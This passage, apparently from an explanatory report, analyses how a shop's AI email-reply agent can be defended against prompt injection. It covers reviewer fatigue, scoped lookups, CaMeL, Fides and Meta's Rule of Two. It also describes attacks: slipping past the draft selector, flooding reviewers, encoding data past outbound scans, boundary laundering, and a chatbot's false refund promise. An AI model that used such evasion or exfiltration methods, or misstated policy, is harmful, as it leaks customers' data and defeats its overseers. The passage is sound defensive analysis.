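The shop should do this calculation separately for each kind of harm. Staff may catch most rude replies, which do little harm, but almost none of the replies to impostors, which may do a lot. In that case, adding the sender's status to the review screen could be worth more than hiring another reviewer.

The formula also treats *p* as fixed, but attackers respond to what the shop does. If one person sends ten hostile messages a day and each has a 1% chance of working, he adds an average of one harmful reply every ten days, which doubles *p* to 2 in 10,000. He will also look for the most valuable records and for any type of message that staff don't review, so both *p* and *L* will be higher in those cases than the shop's past experience suggests. But if reviewers stop 80% of successful injections, the attacker needs five times as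 many attempts to get the same result, and someone may notice the pattern.

The catch rate *c* can also fall as a reviewer checks more drafts. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who catches everything up to a certain number of checks. Each further check lowers the catch rate by two percentage points until it reaches 20%. If the decline began after 50 checks, someone who checked 320 drafts in a day would catch about 37% of the harmful ones on average. At a loss of $10,000, review would then be worth $0.37 per message, which is less than it costs.

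Turan applied the model to 125 actions proposed by a programming agent, with a reviewer capacity of 25 checks. Sending every action to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through, while sending only 64% of the actions let 42% of the dangerous ones through. Turan says this result follows from the assumed fatigue, not from observing people. Reviewers' accuracy may decline less steeply in practice, and Ancker and colleagues found no effect of workload on its own, though even a fresh reviewer makes mistakes.

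Selective review may therefore protect the shop better than reviewing every draft. Suppose the software holds 50 drafts a day, and these include 80% of the harmful ones. One in 625 held drafts would then be harmful. With *c* = 0.8, checking each is worth $1.28 even if a harmful reply costs only $1,000. Two people sharing the work would each have 25 drafts a day, few enough to read with care. Of the other 950 drafts a day, an average of one in 47,500 would be harmful, so checking each would be worth only $0.17 even if a harmful reply cost $10,000.

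All this depends on the selector, the software that decides which drafts to hold. Suppose an attacker learned to write messages that the selector classified as routine, and the share of harmful drafts it held fell from 80% to 20%. Reviewing each held draft would then be worth $0.32 if a harmful reply caused a $1,000 loss, and four-fifths of the harmful replies would be sent without review. A model that reads the incoming message is easy to influence in this way. Rules based on facts that the writer can't simply assert, such as a failed DMARC check or a record found only by name, are harder to fool, though a message from a stolen account would pass both checks.

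An attacker can also overload the reviewers on purpose. In another of Turan's simulations, the attacker hides one harmful action among many harmless ones. When the system sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, adding 50 harmless ones got the harmful action approved 40% of the time. When it sent only 26%, the attack didn't work until the attacker had added about 100. The shop can make this harder by limiting how many held drafts one sender can put in the queue, but an attacker can write from many addresses.

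Staff would learn little about whether the selector still works by reading a random sample of the replies it did not hold. Even if it missed 80% of the harmful drafts, staff who read 50 of the 950 unheld replies each day would find a harmful one only about every eight months. They would learn more by writing to the shop as impostors, in the most ordinary words they can think of, and checking whether the software holds the reply.

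## Which constraints still hold when the model has been deceived?

A limit enforced in ordinary program code holds even when the model has been deceived. Suppose a shop's system prompt forbids revealing one customer's address to another. An attacker may get round this instruction by posing as the customer or by claiming that her case is an exception. But if the software never gave the model her address, the model cannot reveal it.

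Written instructions still offer some protection. Varonis reports that adding email safety rules to its test agent's configuration file reduced the number of successful attacks, though it gives no figures. The rules helped in low-stakes cases but did not fully protect the credentials. Varonis describes the fixes that worked in its tests as architectural, but these rules are text that the model may disregard. Its other recommendations are closer to real constraints, but it reports no separate results for them.

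David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares a language model to a "confused deputy", a program with broad permissions that someone with fewer permissions tricks into acting for them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C argues that a language model will always be confusable, so its owner should limit the damage it can do, and should perhaps not use one where the remaining risk is unacceptable. He recommends that a model's privileges drop to those of the person whose text it is processing, a rule that came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, once the shop's model has read a customer's message, it could do only what she may do herself.

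### Looking up only the writer's own records

The shop can apply this rule to its data scope in four steps:

1. Program code checks that the message has a single From address and passed DMARC for that address's domain.
2. The code finds the customer account stored with exactly that address.
3. It gives the model a lookup tool that works only for that account. The model can ask for the latest order or for a particular order number, but the tool returns nothing from other accounts.
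4. If the message fails the first check or the code finds no account, the tool returns only public information, such as the returns policy.

The restriction has to be in the lookup itself. If the tool returned the orders of both customers named Maria Santos and left the model to ignore the wrong ones, the model would again be deciding who may see what. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) says that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take, so security teams must verify on whose behalf it is acting. The pipeline's database password gives access to every order, so it can't keep one customer's orders from another.

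Varonis similarly recommends matching an agent's data access to the trust level of whoever triggered the task. An agent that handles unverified outside email should not be able to read the whole customer database. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) reaches the same conclusion for a furniture retailer's chatbot. It suggests that the software either block access to other users' data for the whole session or require the customer's credentials before an action such as a return.

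With this restriction, the former partner who writes from a new webmail account learns only the returns policy. An attacker who writes under his own name and injects instructions sees only his own orders, if he has any. His failed lookups may also reveal the attack. David C advises owners to log failed tool calls, because attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works.

With this protection, customers who write from an address the shop doesn't know get a general answer or wait for staff. If they send 5% of the mail, this affects 50 messages a day. The shop also has to keep the addresses in its customer accounts up to date. If the couple once shared an account and his address is still stored with it, the code will show him her new orders.

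### Fixing where the reply goes

Program code can restrict the reply to the address used to open the account. *AgentRedBench* (2026), a collection of attacks on agents connected to business software, includes messages with text meant to redirect the reply to another address. It recommends taking the destination from the source of the original message and never from the message's text.

Sending replies only to the person who wrote in helps when the hostile text comes from a stored record. If a customer's question leads the model to read a delivery note containing an injection, her data still goes to her, not to whoever wrote the note. The restriction does not stop an attacker who writes to the shop himself, because the reply is supposed to go to him.

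Varonis also recommends that an agent never write first to a new address, or do so only after human approval. The shop can easily follow this advice, since its pipeline can answer customers without writing to anyone first. If the rule also covered replies, and 300 of the 1,000 daily messages came from first-time writers, approving the answers at 90 seconds each would take 7.5 hours a day. For replies, the restricted lookup protects the shop better, because it returns no private data that the model could include in an answer to a stranger.

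### Limiting what the reply can contain

With approved templates, the model only chooses a template, and code fills in the details from the order. The model therefore cannot invent a refund policy or repeat an attacker's words. The code can also check that the delivery date is a real date and that the parcel number belongs to the order. The model can still choose the wrong template, and a customer with an unusual question will get a poor answer. Fields that customers fill in themselves also need strict limits, since someone can enter a whole message as their name.

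If the model has already seen a secret, even its choice of template can reveal part of it. With 16 templates, each choice can convey log₂ 16 = 4 bits. A random password of ten letters and digits contains about 60 bits, so a deceived model could in principle reveal it in 15 replies to someone who knew what each template stood for. The shop can prevent this by having the model choose the template before anything private enters its context.

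Links and images need separate treatment because they can send data to someone other than the recipient. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) explains that a model can put private data into a link's web address, which sends the data to the attacker's site when the reader clicks. A remote image may send it as soon as the message is displayed. Willison would allow only links that match approved patterns on trusted sites.

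The shop could send plain text, delete every web address the model writes, and let code add the courier's tracking link. Deleting only the formatted links would not be enough, since many mail programs make any web address clickable. Code could also attach a returns label when a customer needs one, but the model should not be able to choose files. Customers would lose some useful links, and a deceived model could still write a message telling the reader to copy coded text into a website, as in another attack that Willison describes.

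A cap on the number of records the model can read per reply limits how much a single mistake can reveal. If Varonis's agent had been able to read only one customer record per reply, the request that obtained details of 247 business customers would have obtained details of only one. With a rate limit of five replies at once and six more per hour, a single sender would have needed just over 40 hours to collect them all. The cap must count the records the model reads, not those it mentions, because a short summary can draw on hundreds. A one-record cap would require customers with several open orders to write more than once, and it would not protect a woman whose former partner wants only her address.

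An outbound scan checks the finished reply for information that should not be sent. It can look for patterns, such as the format of a card number or an access key, and for exact matches with other customers' addresses. It works well against accidental disclosures. If the model answers from the wrong Maria Santos's order, it will probably copy her address exactly as it appears in the database, so the scan can find it.

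An attacker can ask for the same information in another form. The model might write a number in words, describe a street without naming it, or translate or encode the text. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that a reply can also hide data in invisible characters. The shop can remove those characters, but no list of patterns covers every way to express an address. David C makes the same objection to filters that block known attacks in incoming text. A scan also can't help if the pipeline has accepted an impostor as the customer, because the address in the reply then matches the order.

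### One model that reads and another that acts

The constraints so far can surround a single model. Willison's dual-model pattern divides the work so that the model with access to tools never sees untrusted text. It has three parts:

- The privileged model plans the work and can request actions, but sees only trusted instructions.
- The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools.
- The controller is ordinary software that runs both models, carries out the actions and stores the results.

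Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise her latest email. The privileged model instructs the controller to fetch the email, which the controller stores under a label such as VAR1. The privileged model then requests a summary of VAR1. The controller passes the email to the quarantined model and stores the summary as VAR2. Finally, the privileged model instructs the controller to display VAR2. The privileged model receives only the labels, not the email or its summary, so an injection in the email could distort the summary but could not make the privileged model delete her mail.

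The controller can do without a label only when the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed list of categories. In that case, it can check that the answer is on the list and then show it to the privileged model. The shop could use this to sort its mail into delivery questions, returns and complaints.

Willison called his solution "pretty bad". It makes software more complicated and assistants less pleasant to use. The protection also fails if a single programming mistake lets untrusted text reach the privileged model. He published it because he saw no better way to build an assistant safely at the time.

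### Tracking data with CaMeL

Debenedetti and colleagues, at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, identified a further weakness in 2025. Suppose a user wants to send Bob a document, and Bob's email address is in some meeting notes. The quarantined model has to extract the address from the notes. An injection in the notes could make it return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model would then follow its correct plan but send the document to the attacker.

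Their system, CaMeL, adds checks on the data itself. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, illustrates it with a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send him a reminder:

1. The privileged model turns the request into a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the email.
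3. The quarantined model extracts an address from the email.
4. The interpreter tags the address as coming from an untrusted source. Such tags, called capabilities, record where a value came from and who may read it, and anything derived from the value inherits them.
5. Before sending, the interpreter compares the tags with a security policy. If the address is not one the user trusts, it can ask the user to approve the message.

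*CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that an injection that reaches the quarantined model can change only the value stored in a variable and cannot give the privileged model new instructions. *CaMeLoT* builds on the original system by checking plans before they run, using temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events.

Willison called CaMeL the first credible defence he had seen that did not just add more AI, but Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledged that prompt injection remained unsolved. Someone has to write and maintain CaMeL's policies, and asking users to approve actions brings back approval fatigue. This is less of a burden for the shop than for a general assistant because the shop's pipeline does only one job. The owner could write a few policies once, such as allowing replies only to the address that opened the account.

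### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL in October 2026 on systems where one agent delegates work to others. The researchers adapted AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated office, banking, chat and travel tasks with planted injections. Each model faced 949 attacks in each of three set-ups: without CaMeL, with CaMeL on every agent separately, and with the researchers' extension, multi-CaMeL.

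| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average attack success rate | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

CaMeL made two older models much more resistant to attack, while GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without it. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that GPT-5.5 is immune, because attacks adapted to the model may be stronger than the benchmark's. Zero successes in 949 attempts are also compatible with a true success rate of up to 0.4%.

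The few attacks that got past separate CaMeL agents all used a method called boundary laundering. One agent treats some text as untrusted data but includes it in a request to a second agent, which treats the whole request as instructions from its user. The shop would face this problem if its reply agent passed a customer's words to a separate refund agent. Multi-CaMeL sends instructions and data through separate channels, and its interpreter keeps outside data out of the instructions.

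Giving each agent CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points on 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, a test about industrial equipment. The drop was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered the success rate by another 3.2 points on average. Most failures occurred because the agent had to commit to a plan before seeing the data and could not add steps it later needed. The shop might see a smaller drop, because most questions about parcels need the same few steps.

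CaMeL was also much slower than lighter defences in *ToolFence* (2026), partly because the model has to write a program instead of choosing a tool. A short delay matters less in email than in chat.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) presents a formal model of how information moves through such agents. According to Peters-Gill and colleagues, it identifies two weaknesses in CaMeL. The interpreter can leave a value marked as trusted even though an untrusted condition determined it, and when CaMeL retries after a failure, the pattern of failed attempts can reveal information. Multi-CaMeL has the first weakness but avoids the second because it does not retry. One of Multi-CaMeL's developers, Ilia Shumailov, also worked on the original CaMeL, so independent tests would be welcome.

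These experiments used no policies on what data could go where. They show how well CaMeL stops an injection from adding steps to the plan, but not how well a policy would stop private data from leaving through a step already in the plan, which in a reply pipeline is sending the reply.

### Checking who may read a reply

Microsoft researchers focused on this problem in a related system called Fides. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, label each piece of data with the people who may read it. If a reply draws on records *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, and *R*(*x*) is the set of people allowed to read record *x*, then the permitted readers of the reply are

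*R*(*x*₁) ∩ *R*(*x*₂) ∩ … ∩ *R*(*x*ₙ)

The symbol ∩ keeps only the people who appear in every set. Suppose only a customer and the shop's staff may read that customer's order. Then only staff may read a text based on two customers' orders, so the software would refuse to send it to either customer. The software does not need to recognise private data in the text, so paraphrasing or encoding the data does not help the attacker.

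Fides also labels data as trusted or untrusted, and can limit the type of answer that a quarantined model returns. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, so an owner may let it influence actions that free text is not allowed to influence. Fides stopped every injection in AgentDojo when it had suitable policies, but without policy checks, practical attacks succeeded against every design in the comparison, including Fides.

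With policies enforced, Fides completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more with OpenAI's o1. With the checks turned off, its extra machinery reduced task completion by 6.3%. The labels cover data that goes directly into an output, but an observer might still infer something from the agent's actions, such as whether it sends a message.

### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues place both the dual-model pattern and CaMeL's approach among six ways to restrict an agent. They share a principle: after an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with harmful consequences. The shop could use the patterns as follows:

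| Pattern | How it could work in the shop | What an attacker could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and does not see the results | Trigger an action on the list |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes the steps before it reads outside data | Change the wording of the reply |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each attachment and answers only whether it is an invoice | Get that attachment misclassified |
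| Dual-model | A model without tools reads the message and drafts the reply | Influence the draft |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program, as in CaMeL, and software runs it | Influence text within the program's steps |
| Context-minimisation | The model turns the question into a database query, and software deletes the question before the model writes the reply | Influence the query |

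For a customer-service chatbot, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest the action-selector and context-minimisation patterns. For an assistant in someone's own mailbox, they suggest plan-then-execute, the dual-model pattern and code-then-execute. The three mailbox patterns take their plan from a user the system trusts, but in the shop's pipeline the request comes from the customer, who may be the attacker.

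The shop can solve this by having a programmer write the plans in advance, such as one for deliveries and one for returns. A customer's message would then only determine which plan runs. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "branch steering", and CaMeL allows it too. Each plan must therefore be safe for anyone to start. A plan that cancels an order without further proof of identity would be unsafe even if the software kept its steps fixed.

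### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simpler test for the whole design. In a single session, an agent should have no more than two of three properties:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three properties should not operate autonomously. Meta requires human approval or "another reliable means of validation". The properties resemble Willison's three conditions for data theft, but property C also covers actions that don't disclose data, such as deleting a file.

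Meta applies the rule to an email assistant. Without A, the assistant would read mail only from trustworthy senders, which a support mailbox can't do. Without B, it would have no access to private data, so the shop could answer questions about opening hours but not about orders. Without C, it would send only to trusted recipients or after a person had checked the draft. An agent may also change its configuration during a session, for example by giving up its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

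Under a literal reading of the rule, an automatic reply about an order has all three properties. The shop could argue that the verified customer is a trusted recipient for her own data, or that checking the account in code is reliable validation. I find both arguments reasonable, but the rule does not settle the matter because it is based on whether data is private, and the shop needs to know whom it is private from.

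The rule also sounds safer than it is. According to Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), its diagram labels every combination of two properties "Safe", yet an agent without private data could still send abuse in the shop's name or cancel orders. In its text, Meta acknowledges that the rule does not protect against spam, agents' mistakes or misinformation in a reply. Evoke Security (2025) objects that relying on human approval shifts the burden to users, who often fail at it.

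### When an answer needs both the message and private data

Separating the models helps least when a single model has to read a stranger's words and private data together. Suppose a customer asks whether the shop received the change of address she sent in March, whether it applies to both of her orders, and whether the parcels will arrive before she leaves on Thursday. A template won't answer this well, and a model needs to read her message together with her orders and some earlier correspondence.

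In the dual-model pattern, the quarantined model would receive all of these and write a draft, which the privileged model would send without reading. If the lookup searches the whole mailbox and an attacker's message contains an injection, the quarantined model could put other customers' addresses into the draft, and the privileged model would send it to the attacker as designed. The data would leak even though the quarantined model used no tools, the privileged model received no hostile text, and the reply went to the person who wrote in. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge that the quarantined model can still reveal any sensitive data it was given.

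CaMeL has the same problem if it has no policy on who may read the data. A policy like the one in Fides would stop the leak, because the software would not send the attacker a draft based on other customers' records. But if the model searched 20 customers' orders to find the right one, the draft would inherit the restrictions of all 20, and the software would also block a legitimate reply.

This conflict disappears if the lookup returns only the writer's own records. She may read every record in the model's context, so she may also read anything the model writes from them. An injection can make the answer rude, false or useless, but cannot make it disclose another customer's records. This holds even if the model fails to resist the injection and the attacker controls every word of the reply.

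The guarantee covers only the data that the lookup controls, so the system prompt should contain no secrets, and the model should start each message without memories of other customers. The earlier correspondence also needs checking, in case an employee pasted someone else's details into an answer. The fixed destination is still necessary, because a hostile note in the customer's own records could otherwise make the model send her data elsewhere.

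With context-minimisation, the model could instead turn such a message into a query for two orders and the latest address change, and the software could delete the message before the model writes the answer. Hostile instructions would then be unlikely to reach the final text, but so would useful details, such as her departure on Thursday.

### Stolen accounts and false answers

None of this stops an attacker who writes from the customer's stolen email account. A more suspicious model may not help much either, because the message comes from a sender the system trusts. In *ClawSafety* (2026), a study of attacks on AI agents, requests for data succeeded most often when they appeared to come from a team leader or direct manager, while the agents rejected messages from unknown addresses regardless of content.

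The shop can reduce the damage by keeping the most sensitive fields out of its replies. One of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' examples is a chatbot that retrieves a link to the customer's last order. If the order page requires a login and a code from the customer's phone, the thief learns little from the email. Some honest customers will find it annoying to log in just to see where their parcel is going. But if the thief can reset the customer's password by email and the shop asks for no second proof of identity, the login page adds almost no protection.

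False statements are harder to constrain because they need not involve private data. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a customer who tries to manipulate a car dealer's chatbot into offering a large discount, and "screenshot attacks", in which someone gets a company's chatbot to write something embarrassing and publishes it. In both cases the reply goes to the person who sent the message, who is entitled to read it, so neither the restricted lookup nor the fixed destination blocks it.

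Code can check statements when it has a reliable source. It can compare a delivery date with the courier's data and an amount with the order, much as Wu and colleagues' defence checked claims about a mailbox against the mail provider's records. It can also hold any reply that mentions a refund. But a model can promise that a customer "won't be out of pocket" without giving an amount or using the word "refund". Templates are safer for promises if someone who knows the policy has written them. Air Canada's chatbot disclosed nobody's data and answered the person who had asked, so neither a narrow data scope nor an outbound scan for personal data would have stopped its false promise. An approved template stating the airline's actual rule on bereavement fares could have stopped it.
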